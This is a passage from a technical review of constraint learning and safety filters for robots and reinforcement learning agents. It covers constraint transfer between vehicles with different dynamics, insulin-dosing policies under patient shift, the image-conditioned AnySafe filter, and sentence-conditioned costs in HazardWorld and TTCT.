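An older method uses knowledge of the dynamics to avoid learning the tube. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the learner knows how the system moves and what the expert is minimising in each task. The algorithm samples trajectories that the system could have followed at a lower cost than the expert's. As with the aisles, each of these must break the unknown constraint somewhere. The algorithm then divides the space into cells and looks for a set of unsafe cells that includes at least one cell from every lower-cost trajectory and none from the demonstrations.

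Suppose a trajectory through cells 3, 4 and 5 would do better on the task objective than a demonstration. If the demonstrations cross 3 and 4, cell 5 must be unsafe. If they cross only 3, the unsafe cell could be 4 or 5. The true failure set is always one of the possible explanations, so any cell that is unsafe in all of them belongs to it. The cells known to be unsafe therefore never include a state that is merely too close to the failure set to stop in time, but they may omit parts of the failure set. The method also needs accurate dynamics, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* analyses how errors in the assumed dynamics distort the recovered constraint.

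### Two simulated cars and one obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested their theory on a Dubins car, a simple simulated vehicle whose state is its position and heading. The car has a nominal forward speed of 0.6, and its controls change the speed and the turning rate. Both controls range from −1.5 to 1.5 in an agile version of the car and from −0.7 to 0.7 in a less agile version. A disturbance can push either car by up to 0.6 along each axis. The true constraint is a circular obstacle of radius 1.

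In full reverse, the agile car backs away from the obstacle at 0.9, faster than the disturbance can push it forward. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance can carry it into an obstacle directly ahead. Its tube should therefore extend further beyond the obstacle than the agile car's.

Experts trained with full knowledge of the obstacle supplied about 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals. Kim and colleagues' algorithm then learned a cost between −1 and 1 for each car, and states with a cost above 0.6 counted as unsafe. For comparison, a numerical solver computed the true tubes on a grid of 8 million cells.

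Each learned set resembled its own car's tube, and the less agile car had the larger one. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that few experts visited. More tasks would have helped, but each task requires training a complete reinforcement learning policy.

A simple way to check what such a cost contains is to turn the car on the spot. If the cost changes, it must contain more than the obstacle, which depends only on position. The tube also depends on heading, because a car close to the obstacle may be able to escape if it faces away.

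For the agile car, the tube and the obstacle nearly coincide. Qadri and colleagues note that research on constraint learning commonly uses agile systems, which gives the impression that these methods recover the failure set. The ant that Anwar and colleagues used probably coasts very little, so its tube would be thin with either two or four working legs. This may be why the learned cost still worked after they disabled two of them. Their result is weak evidence of how well a learned cost would work for a heavy vehicle on a wet floor.

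### Transfer between stronger and weaker robots

A constraint learned from the less agile car makes the agile one too cautious. Qadri and colleagues expect the agile car to take longer paths, because it has to avoid states in which it would be safe. For example, with 15 metres of clear road ahead, the car with stronger brakes could safely drive at 12.2 m/s, but a constraint learned from the one with weaker brakes limits it to 8.7 m/s.

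Transferring a constraint from the agile car to the less agile one looks more dangerous than the reverse, because the constraint permits states in which the less agile car can no longer avoid the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues warn that the less agile car will probably enter unsafe regions and hit the obstacle during exploration.

However, their proof implies that this transfer should be harmless once training is complete. The agile car's tube contains the obstacle and lies inside the less agile car's tube. Any policy that always keeps the less agile car out of the smaller tube must therefore also keep it out of the larger one. In the ideal case, training against the transferred constraint leads to the same policy as training against the true one.

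In the braking example, this conclusion depends on how the weaker car uses the learned cost. Suppose the cost was learned from the stronger car. At 10 m/s, it applies within 10 metres of the wall. If the weaker car starts to brake at 15 metres, it enters the costly states 5 metres from the wall, still moving at 7.1 m/s. A policy trained on the weaker car can learn from that cost to brake earlier, at 20 metres. But a controller that only checks whether the next state is costly would not brake until 10 metres, and would hit the wall at 7.1 m/s. A policy trained on the stronger car and transferred unchanged could do the same.

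The transfer is therefore harmless only if the new policy plans far enough ahead under its own dynamics. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost 300 steps away has only 5 per cent of its full weight, so the policy may get little warning. Learning from collisions is acceptable in a simulator but not around people in a warehouse.

Robots can also differ in more than one ability. If one brakes harder and the other turns faster, neither robot's tube contains the other's. A policy that never enters the old robot's tube is still safe, because that tube contains the failure set, but it may have to give up routes that only the new robot could use safely.

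### Removing the old robot from the constraint

Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, a way to recover the failure set itself. Experts would demonstrate the same rule under several different dynamics, and the algorithm would learn a constraint from each set of demonstrations. Taking the minimum of the learned costs would then forbid only the states that every constraint forbids, which include the failure set because it lies inside every tube.

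For cars that brake at 2.5, 5 and 10 m/s², the tubes at 10 m/s start 20, 10 and 5 metres from the wall. Their intersection is the last 5 metres, which is the tube of the car with the best brakes, so the other two cars add nothing. The intersection is still larger than the failure set. Robots with different strengths would help more, because if one can stop in time and another can swerve, the intersection excludes states that either can escape.

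Learning errors are a more serious problem, because the intersection leaves out any part of the failure set that even one constraint misses. If five learned constraints each miss a different 2 per cent of the failure set, their intersection misses 10 per cent. Taking the minimum reduces excessive caution but misses more hazards, which is a poor trade for a safety constraint. The new robot also has to compute its own tube from the recovered failure set, a kind of calculation that *AnySafe* does inside a learned world model.

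Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. In the braking example, the cost could take distance as its input but not speed. Even the car with weak brakes can safely be 1 metre from the wall if it moves slowly enough. With full coverage, its demonstrations therefore include every distance except zero, so a cost based on distance alone can forbid only the wall itself. Chirra and colleagues similarly left velocity and acceleration out of the cost they transferred to Doggo. But a cost that leaves out speed cannot express a rule such as a lower speed limit near pedestrians.

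### Reward correction or an explicit cost

Some methods learn a correction to the reward, rather than a separate cost, so that the expert's behaviour is optimal. This correction can be too small under a new reward, as the fixed penalty is in the detour example from Liu and colleagues. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that new dynamics can also make a learned punishment ineffective.

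*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares reward correction with explicit constraint inference. In its example, the winds and the rewards both change, and the unsafe path becomes the better one despite the correction. Even if the rewards stayed the same, a headwind that slows the robot on the safe path could be enough to make the unsafe path better. A hard constraint on the unsafe state would still rule that path out.

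Reward correction needs less data than constraint inference. Apart from constants, the upper bounds that Yue and colleagues compare differ by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This factor is 100 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$, though the difference in practice may be much smaller. Constraint inference needs the extra samples to estimate which of the actions the expert avoided would have earned more than the expert's own behaviour, because only those actions need an extra cost.

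For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that a transferred cost prevents forbidden actions that would earn more reward than the expert's behaviour in both the old and the new environment. The guarantee does not cover forbidden actions that would earn more only in the new environment, such as a shortcut through an aisle that no earlier delivery needed. With a positive budget, the guarantee fails even for actions that would earn more in both environments, because the new dynamics can offset their cost. Even then, an explicit cost has the advantage that changes in the reward do not affect it.

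A policy can be safe and still earn too little. If the true constraint stays the same, Yue and colleagues bound the loss from using the transferred cost by

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{d_1^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}}{2},\ \frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma_R}\right\},$$

where $d_1$ measures the error in the learned cost, $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the old and new dynamics in a geometric representation, $\varepsilon_1$ bounds the loss under the new reward with the old dynamics, and $\eta$ and $\sigma_R$ are constants. If the dynamics do not change, the angle is zero and the first term disappears, however large $d_1$ is. An error that is harmless under the old dynamics can therefore matter under new ones. Forbidding the whole tube instead of the failure set is an error of this kind. The theorem also assumes that policies visit every permitted state with at least some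 minimum frequency, which again requires broad coverage.

Yue and colleagues tested both approaches in four gridworlds, where an agent must reach a goal without entering forbidden cells. The agent took a random action 5 per cent of the time in the original environments and 10 per cent in the new ones. The reward at the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 across the four gridworlds. Learning was faster with reward correction in the original environments, but reward correction led to unsafe policies in the new ones. With explicit costs, violations fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's.

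This is good evidence that explicit costs work better when rewards change, but weaker evidence about changed dynamics. A correction learned when the goal was worth 1 can easily be too small when it is worth 15. Doubling the noise makes slips more frequent but does not change which cells the agent can slip into, so the experiment does not test a change like the doubling of a car's stopping distance.

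### A known cost and unfamiliar patients

A fixed policy can be unsafe under new dynamics even when the cost is correct. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) studies this problem with simulated diabetes patients. The agents recommend insulin doses and meals, and the researchers specify the cost in advance. The target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL for every patient, but patients differ in how they absorb and respond to insulin, and the agent cannot observe these differences.

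As in the braking example, the danger begins before the failure, because insulin takes time to act. A patient who has just taken too much insulin may be in range at 120 mg/dL but heading for dangerously low glucose. The cost therefore includes a forecast for the next two hours. Kwon and colleagues judged the policies by clinical measures instead of this cost.

Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, each policy on a single patient. The training covered three age groups and three treatment settings (type 1 diabetes, and type 2 with and without an insulin pump). They then tested the policies without further training on nine other patients per diabetes type. The table gives the average percentage of time that glucose was in the target range, followed by a risk index that increases when glucose is too high or too low.

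| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Change in time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3%; 4.09 | 76.7%; 5.72 | −10.6 points |
| FOCOPS | 88.1%; 3.50 | 75.4%; 6.27 | −12.7 points |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3%; 4.07 | 75.2%; 6.23 | −10.1 points |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8%; 4.80 | 74.4%; 6.60 | −8.4 points |
| PCPO | 36.7%; 20.34 | 38.8%; 19.97 | +2.0 points |

The safety targets were glucose in range more than 80 per cent of the time and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average on the training patient, but none met either target on unseen patients. PCPO did not get worse on unseen patients, but it had not learned to control glucose in the first place.

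Training on one patient is a severe test, and policies trained on many patients might generalise better. The evaluation runs also lasted seven simulated days, compared with one in training, which may account for part of the decline. Even so, the results show why it matters whether a policy plans under its own dynamics, since these policies learned doses that were safe for one patient and then used them on others.

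Kwon and colleagues added a shield that predicts how each patient will respond. Its model combines several basic glucose trajectories, using weights fitted to the patient's recent history. The shield forecasts glucose for each of the policy's most likely actions and penalises those whose forecasts leave a safe range. The lower limit for forecasts is 80 mg/dL, a margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit.

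For type 2 patients with pumps, the shield increased time in range by 14.2 percentage points with PPO-Lagrangian and 13.5 with CPO. For type 1 patients, the changes ranged from −0.2 to +8.1 points. For type 2 patients without pumps, PPO-Lagrangian's time in range rose by 4.5 points, but glucose became more variable. PCPO's time in range stayed below 46 per cent in every setting, since the shield can only choose among the actions that the policy proposes.

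Kwon and colleagues prove that an action the shield permits is unlikely to cause low glucose, provided that the forecast rarely overestimates glucose by more than the margin. This condition must hold for each new patient, and unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts. The shield also makes risky actions less likely but does not forbid them. To prevent repeated overcorrection, it stops checking forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, so the original policy is in control around the clinical limit of 70.

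A similar approach can help robots when friction or mass changes between runs. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses recent movements to estimate a short list of numbers that describe the current dynamics. Both the policy and its shield take these numbers as input, so they can adapt without retraining. A warehouse robot could use such a system to brake earlier on a wet floor, but it would need to make a few movements there first to estimate the floor's grip. It would also need a learned cost that marks only the pedestrian lane and doesn't include the stopping distance of the robot that supplied the demonstrations.

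## Giving the forbidden outcome as an image: AnySafe

Demonstrations mix the outcomes a rule forbids with the situations in which one particular robot could not avoid them. AnySafe, a system published in September 2025 and presented at a robotics conference in 2026, separates the two. The user supplies a picture of the forbidden outcome, such as chocolates in one corner of a table, and the system determines which situations would make that outcome unavoidable. The user can change the picture at any time without retraining the system, so the forbidden region can differ from one run to the next.

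### Latent safety filters

AnySafe extends the latent safety filter proposed in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025). The filter is meant for failures that are easy to see but hard to write down, such as spilling the contents of a bag. It uses a world model, a network trained on recorded runs to predict what the robot will observe next. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier trained on labelled images classifies latent states as failures or not.

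Reinforcement learning then runs entirely inside the world model. It produces a fallback policy that steers away from failure as well as it can, and a value function that estimates how close the robot will come to failure under that policy. In operation, another controller or a person drives the robot, and the fallback policy takes over only when the next action would lead to a state whose value is too low. These low-value states are the latent version of the backward reachable tube.

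Training the classifier fixes the failure set, so someone would have to label new images and train a new filter to forbid a different part of the table.

### From a picture to a threshold

AnySafe replaces the classifier with a comparison between the robot's current latent state $z$ and the latent state $z_c$ of the user's picture. A small network called the projector first maps each of them to a vector of 32 numbers, $\tilde z$ and $\tilde z_c$. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones:

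$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\,\mathrm{sim}(\tilde z, \tilde z_c).$$

The lower this margin, the closer the robot is to the forbidden outcome. A violation is defined by similarity to an image, so which states count as violations depends on what the projector represents as similar.

The projector learns this from pairs of images with a target similarity that the researchers compute. For a simulated car, the target is

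$$s = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{\sqrt{2}},\ -1\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres between the car's positions in the two images. Two images of the car in the same place have a target of 1. At half a metre apart the target is 0.82, and at one metre it is 0.29.

The system still needs to know how similar is too similar. For this it uses conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out examples. Someone labels pairs of images according to whether they show the same failure. From the $N$ pairs that do, AnySafe takes the margins, sorts them in increasing order, and uses number $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\delta$. If new pairs come from the same distribution as the calibration pairs, then

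$$P\big(\ell(z; z_c) \le \delta \,\big|\, \text{the pair shows the same failure}\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

Suppose two positions of the car count as the same failure if they are within 0.5 metres of each other. With a perfect projector, the threshold $\delta$ would be about −0.82. A car 0.4 metres from the forbidden position has a margin of −0.89 and counts as a failure, while one 0.6 metres away has a margin of −0.75 and does not. The guarantee limits only missed failures, so a threshold that treated every state as a failure would also satisfy it.

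To train the value function, AnySafe repeatedly draws a random image from the world model's training data and treats it as the forbidden outcome. The value function has to satisfy

$$V(z; z_c) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z; z_c) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z; z_c),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z'; z_c)\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the value is roughly the lowest margin the robot will meet if it evades as well as possible. If its best escape passes through margins of −0.3, −0.6 and −0.4, the value is −0.6. Only the worst moment counts, not a total over the run, so the filter has no budget to spend.

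At run time, the user's picture gives $z_c$, and the filter allows an action only if the value of the predicted next state is above $\delta$. In the example, the value of −0.6 is above the $\delta$ of −0.82, so the filter allows the action.

The user can change the threshold without retraining, because subtracting $\delta$ from every margin lowers every minimum and maximum in the equation by $\delta$, and therefore the value too. *AnySafe* proves this for an exact solution of the equation. The trained value function is only an approximation, and the conformal guarantee applies to the similarity, not the value. The method assumes that the approximation errors are small.

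### Fifty forbidden places for a simulated car

The first study used a car that drives at a constant 1 metre per second in a square 3 metres wide. It cannot stop or turn more tightly than a radius of 0.8 metres. The world model was trained on 4,000 runs of random driving without failure labels. Calibration used 3,000 further images, a radius of 0.5 metres and $\alpha = 0.005$.

The researchers tested the value function with 50 constraint images, comparing its output for each position and heading with a near-exact solution computed on a grid. They also ran the fallback policy from 250 starting states in which the car could still stay safe. The safe rate is the share of those runs in which the car stayed safe.

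| Filter | What it receives | Forbidden region | False-positive rate | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, fixed | True state | One, in the centre | 0.030 | 0.960 |
| Privileged, adaptable | True state | Any | 0.050 | 0.988 |
| Latent, fixed, with classifier | Images | One, in the centre | 0.041 | 0.908 |
| Latent, fixed, with similarity | Images | One, in the centre | 0.080 | 0.904 |
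| AnySafe | Images | Any | 0.082 | 0.924 |
| AnySafe without projector | Images | Any | 0.480 | 0.836 |

False positives are the dangerous errors here, because a false positive is an unsafe state that the filter accepts. The published precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 78 per cent of the tested states are "positive". The forbidden circle covers about 9 per cent of the floor, so "positive" must mean safe.

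AnySafe's safe rate of 0.924 is slightly above the 0.908 of the filter built for a single region, but the difference is only four runs in 250. Making the filter adaptable therefore caused no measurable loss of safety. Working from images did make it less safe. AnySafe entered the forbidden circle in 19 runs, compared with 3 for the adaptable filter that received the car's true position and heading.

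Replacing the classifier with a similarity score roughly doubled a fixed filter's false-positive rate, the share of unsafe states it accepted, from 0.041 to 0.080. Making the filter adaptable then raised the rate only to 0.082. The continuous similarity score makes the constraint adjustable, but in this study it separated safe from unsafe states less accurately than a classifier trained for one region.

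Without the projector, the filter accepted nearly half of all unsafe states. The raw latent states must contain the car's position, because the projector recovers it from them. But they also contain much that is irrelevant to this rule, so their overall similarity is a poor measure of distance.

Calibration changed the size of the forbidden region as intended. With one trained value function and thresholds for radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. Each average is above the radius but slightly below *AnySafe*'s target, which is the radius plus a margin of 0.1 metres. Between 8 and 12 per cent of the runs still entered the circle.

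Some of those failures may come from the value function, which no calibration covers. Jang and Xiao (2026) argue in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that a single network covering a whole family of constraints is bound to rate some unsafe states as safe and some safe states as unsafe. States wrongly rated as safe concentrate in situations that the training data rarely covers, such as crowded obstacles. They train the network to make its predicted safe region as large as possible, with a penalty that pushes errors to the cautious side. This method produced almost no collisions in tests with a similar simulated car, but it needs known dynamics and obstacles described as circles, which a user with only a picture cannot supply.

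### What the representation has to keep

Two variations on the car study show what information the filter needs. In the first, the researchers grouped the latent states into nine clusters and trained the filter only on their centres, or prototypes. At run time, the system replaced the user's image with the nearest prototype. The false-positive rate rose from 0.082 to 0.221, and the safe rate fell to 0.904.

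*AnySafe* takes this as evidence that the filter needs varied constraints in training to interpolate between them. That is plausible, but the test also moved the forbidden region. If the nine prototypes were evenly spaced over the floor, a user's image could be up to 0.7 metres from the nearest one, more than the radius of the forbidden circle. The filter would then block the wrong area, however well it had learned the nine constraints. Giving the same filter the user's original image would have been a cleaner test of interpolation.

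The second variation replaced both the robot's latent state and the constraint's with their projected versions, and the safe rate fell to 0.504. The projector's training target depends only on position, so its training did not require it to keep the car's heading. But the value function depends on heading, as the tubes for Qadri and colleagues' cars did, because a car driving straight at the centre of the circle has to start turning about half a metre before the edge.

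So a representation that is ideal for recognising a violation can be poor for preventing it. AnySafe avoids this problem by using the projected vectors only to compute similarity and giving the full latent states to the value function and the fallback policy.

A third result is harder to explain. When AnySafe projected only the constraint and kept the robot's full latent state, the false-positive rate improved to 0.064 but the safe rate fell to 0.828. Lost heading information should not be the reason, because the filter still received the car's current heading, and the forbidden circle is the same whichever way the pictured car was facing. The value function distinguished safe states from unsafe ones well, but the fallback policy trained with it was worse at staying safe, so a filter's accuracy as a monitor is not enough to judge it by.

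### Sweeping chocolates with a robot arm

In the second study, a real robot arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush while a camera recorded the scene. The researchers trained the world model on 1,300 trajectories, 300 steered by a person and 1,000 of random movements. Its encoder was DINOv2, an existing image network that they left unchanged. They trained the projector on 300 labelled trajectories, with target similarities based on the positions of the objects' centres of mass in the image. They calibrated with 4,000 labelled images and $\alpha = 0.1$, a much looser setting than for the car.

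For the main test, the researchers recorded 30 runs in which the arm swept chocolates close to the region shown in a constraint image. They then replayed the same commands from the same starting positions with the filter on. In less than 2 per cent of cases, the chocolates came closer to the forbidden region than the threshold allowed. AnySafe also had a higher success rate than a set of three fixed filters, each trained for one region of the table.

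That comparison is stronger evidence of the need for adaptation than of the filter's quality. The system with fixed filters assigned each constraint image to one of its three regions, so it could not represent a forbidden area anywhere else. A fairer comparison is within those three regions, where AnySafe's safety values were similar to those of the specialised filters.

The researchers then chose a constraint image in which the chocolates lay between the second and third regions. They replayed a recorded sweep of the chocolates across the table, and AnySafe's value function classified the area as unsafe, while none of the fixed filters did. This is a useful but small demonstration of interpolation. It measured safety values along a recorded trajectory, without the filter intervening.

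A last test replayed 15 sweeps at each of two calibration levels. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the filter intervened earlier and kept the chocolates further away than at $\alpha = 0.1$.

### How arbitrary the constraints are

*AnySafe* claims to adapt to "arbitrary" constraints given as images, and its project page calls the area between the two regions a "new unseen constraint". That area was new to the fixed filters, but the paper acknowledges that the method assumes constraint images come from those seen in world-model training, and that generalising to unseen constraints remains an open problem. The evidence supports moving a forbidden region to many places within a familiar scene without retraining, which is more than any of the budget experiments showed but far less than adapting to arbitrary constraints.

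AnySafe also fixes the kind of constraint in advance. A photograph of chocolates in a corner could mean "keep objects out of this corner", "do not let the chocolates touch" or "do not leave the brush lying there". AnySafe always takes the first meaning, because the researchers labelled similarity by object position. These dense labels remove most of the guesswork that TraCeS faces with binary verdicts, but only because a person has already decided that position is the feature that matters.

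In the warehouse, an operator could photograph the robot in the pedestrian lane. A filter trained with position labels would then forbid the area around the photographed spot, not the lane itself. A long lane might need several photographs, and the filter would still learn nothing about the painted markings. If the site repainted the lane along another wall, the operator would have to take new photographs, which would show a floor that was not in the world model's training data.

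Pictures from outside the training data are risky for both the filter and the user. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn that latent filters can confidently rate hazardous situations as safe when those situations are outside the world model's training data. They use the model's uncertainty as a warning sign.

The closest test from 2026, in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, specifies the constraint in words instead of pictures. A simulated arm had to avoid whichever object the instruction named. In a pick-and-place task, it hit the named object in 26 per cent of runs when the object had appeared in the filter's training, and in 52 per cent when the object was new. The vision-language model that supplied the features had probably been trained on images of such objects, so even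 the new objects were a fairly easy test. These results give no reason to expect AnySafe to cope with unfamiliar pictures.

### What a picture or an encoder can leave out

Even a familiar image may not show what the user wants to forbid. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. A filter with a fixed constraint and only a colour camera failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while a filter that also had an infrared camera succeeded every time. Temperature is barely visible in a colour photograph, so a user could not reliably specify "too hot" with one either.

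In the same work, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A photograph can show spilled rice, but not whether there is rice in the bottle. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent. AnySafe would face the same difficulty, since it could represent the forbidden outcome and still fail to predict it.

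Encoders sometimes discard a relevant object that the camera shows. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. A classifier trained on a frozen world model's latent states failed to distinguish the scenes in any pair: it rejected both pushes in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116. Adding safety labels to the world model's training allowed only 10 per cent of the pairs to be told apart, compared with 86 per cent for a separate encoder trained directly on the labels.

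The test used a classifier, but AnySafe's projector would have the same problem, since it receives only the information the encoder has kept. The failure in the car study was different, because the latent states there contained the position and the projector could extract it. The maze results come from one environment and one world model, and another encoder might have kept information about the block.

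They also show that a guarantee from conformal calibration can hold for failures overall while one kind of failure gets through much more often. Mootz and colleagues calibrated every filter to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe pushes, and overall the filters did so. But the filter on the frozen latent states accepted 15 per cent of the pushes that were unsafe because of the block. For AnySafe, a recall guarantee averaged over many constraint images may therefore not hold for the particular image a user has chosen.

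Better calibration cannot always compensate for a poor encoder. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system in which the latent model's predictions are exact and the filter always reports that the system is safe, while a hidden quantity drives the real system further and further into danger. No monitor that receives only the latent states and actions can detect this. If the hidden quantity settles on its own, a larger safety margin can be enough.

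In *JEPA-Shield* (2026), Kim, Yuceel and colleagues also predict the future with a latent world model, but they convert its predictions back into physical motion and check that motion directly instead of measuring similarity. A second network marks the unsafe areas in the current camera image. The system then checks for collisions, for leaving the workspace and, with a trailer, for jackknifing. It allows for prediction errors by checking a calibrated range of possible positions around the predicted path. In 288 simulated parking trials it never violated a constraint, and it parked successfully in 82 to 99 per cent of them, depending on the task.

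An operator can inspect this kind of constraint and adjust it in metres or degrees, which is hard to do with a similarity between two lists of numbers. But an engineer has to write down each type of constraint. The network that marks unsafe areas also learned from labelled examples, so here too a person decided beforehand what "unsafe" means.

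## Giving the rule as a sentence: the TTCT experiments

A sentence can state a rule about the order of two events, such as "sound the horn before crossing", which a photograph of the warehouse robot in the pedestrian lane cannot express. It can also state a count, a distance or an exception. A learned cost that takes a sentence as input has to indicate whether the run so far has broken the stated rule, which is harder when that rule was not used in training.

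### HazardWorld: new sentences for old rules

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced HazardWorld, a benchmark whose grid task several later systems reuse. In this task, an agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a 13 by 13 grid, seeing only a 7 by 7 area at a time. Some squares contain lava, water or grass, and the agent receives a sentence describing what to avoid. Online workers wrote 984 of these sentences for the grid. Some limit the number of visits ("You can get in lava, but only once"), some set a minimum distance, and some make one material dangerous after contact with another.

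The accompanying system, POLCO, has an interpreter and a policy. The interpreter takes the sentence and the agent's current view, and outputs a mask, which is a 7 by 7 table with a 1 for each square that contains a forbidden object. It also predicts how many visits the sentence allows. For "don't walk on water after walking on grass", the correct mask is empty until the agent has stepped on grass, and marks the water after that.

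Yang and colleagues trained the interpreter on the true mask for each view, so it did not need to infer from a verdict which square had broken the rule. They then trained the policy on the interpreter's costs. For evaluation, they held back 20 per cent of the sentences and changed the value of the key from 3 to −3. They kept the interpreter frozen and fine-tuned the policy on the new reward without true costs. On the grid, POLCO earned more reward and exceeded its limits by less than a network that received the sentence and the view but no mask.

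This early result concerns new wordings, since Yang and colleagues state that the possible constraints are the same in evaluation as in training. They had asked each worker to write a constraint based on either a dangerous material and a number or two materials. With three materials and limits from 0 to 5, there are only 18 rules about the number of visits. A held-out sentence allowing one visit to lava therefore rewords a rule that had already appeared in training.

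A second experiment came closer to testing a new rule. Yang and colleagues gave the agent several sentences at once, although its policy had trained with one at a time, and added the masks together. POLCO again did better than the baseline. But the interpreter still processed each sentence separately, so the experiment shows that the policy can handle a fuller mask but does not test whether the interpreter can interpret a new compound rule.

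Later work removed the need for true masks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) predicts costs with language models already trained on large amounts of text, and its agents never receive the true costs. Each of its constraints names a type of hazard to avoid, so predicting costs requires no memory of earlier steps.

### How TTCT compares a run with a sentence

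*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses rules that depend on the whole run. Its system, the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT), learns from runs, each paired with a sentence stating a rule that the run breaks. Each run ends at step $T$, where it first breaks that rule.

One rule in the TTCT experiments is "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!" Suppose a run has four steps: grass, lava, floor, grass. Only the last step breaks the rule, because the first step on grass came before the lava.

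TTCT has separate encoders for runs and sentences. The trajectory encoder is a causal transformer, which computes a vector $H_t$ for each step from that step and the ones before it. The text encoder is BERT, an existing language model, which turns the sentence $y$ into a vector $L$. Both kinds of vector have 512 numbers, and TTCT compares them by cosine similarity, multiplied by a learned scale $e^{\alpha}$:

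$$\mathrm{sim}_t(\tau,y) = e^{\alpha}\,\frac{H_t \cdot L}{\lVert H_t\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert} .$$

AnySafe uses the same measure to compare two images. In TTCT, a high similarity is supposed to mean that by step $t$ the run $\tau$ has broken the rule stated in the sentence.

#### The contrastive loss

Training takes 194 pairs at a time and compares the last vector of every run with every sentence in the batch. For one run, the similarities become shares that add up to 1:

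$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}_T(\tau,y_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}_T(\tau,y_j))} .$$

Suppose the batch contains only four sentences. The example run violates "After you touch lava, don't step on grass" and "Don't touch lava", which are labelled 1, but not "Don't touch water" or "After you touch water, don't step on lava", which are labelled 0. TTCT applies the same exponential formula to these labels, which gives target shares of 0.37, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.13. The contrastive loss averages two terms. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted shares and these targets, which measures how far apart they are. The second is the same measure, computed for each sentence across all the runs.

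This loss can train the text encoder to distinguish sentences that differ only in word order. "After you touch lava, don't step on grass" and "After you touch grass, don't step on lava" contain the same words, but a run that goes from lava to floor to grass violates only the first. If both sentences are in the training data, the loss is larger when the encoder gives them the same vector.

#### The within-trajectory loss

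The contrastive loss considers only the end of each run. Another loss trains TTCT to tell the violating step from the earlier ones, using shares within a single run:

$$p_t = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}_t(\tau,y))}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp(\mathrm{sim}_k(\tau,y))}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{WT} = -\frac{1}{T}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log(1-p_t) + \log p_T\Big).$$

If all four steps of the example have the same similarity to the sentence, each share is 0.25 and the loss is 0.56. If the similarities are 1, 2, 1 and 4, the shares are 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81, and the loss falls to 0.10. To reach this lower loss, the encoder has to give the two visits to grass different vectors, and the relevant difference is the visit to lava that came between them.

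An encoder could also reduce this loss by making the similarity rise with each step, regardless of the sentence, because every training run ends at its violation. The contrastive loss discourages this shortcut because it requires different similarities for different sentences at the end of the same run.

#### From similarity to cost

A signal that appears only at the violation gives a policy little to learn from. TTCT therefore adds a layer that assigns costs to the earlier steps. From the sentence alone, it predicts a total cost $\hat C(y)$ between 0 and 1. For each step, it predicts

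$$\hat c_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(F^c(e_t H_t,\, L)\big), \qquad e_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathrm{sim}_t(\tau,y)),$$

where $F^c$ is a small network and the sigmoid function keeps each value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between the total and the sum of the costs before the violation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CA} = \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat c_t - \hat C(y)\Big)^2 .$$

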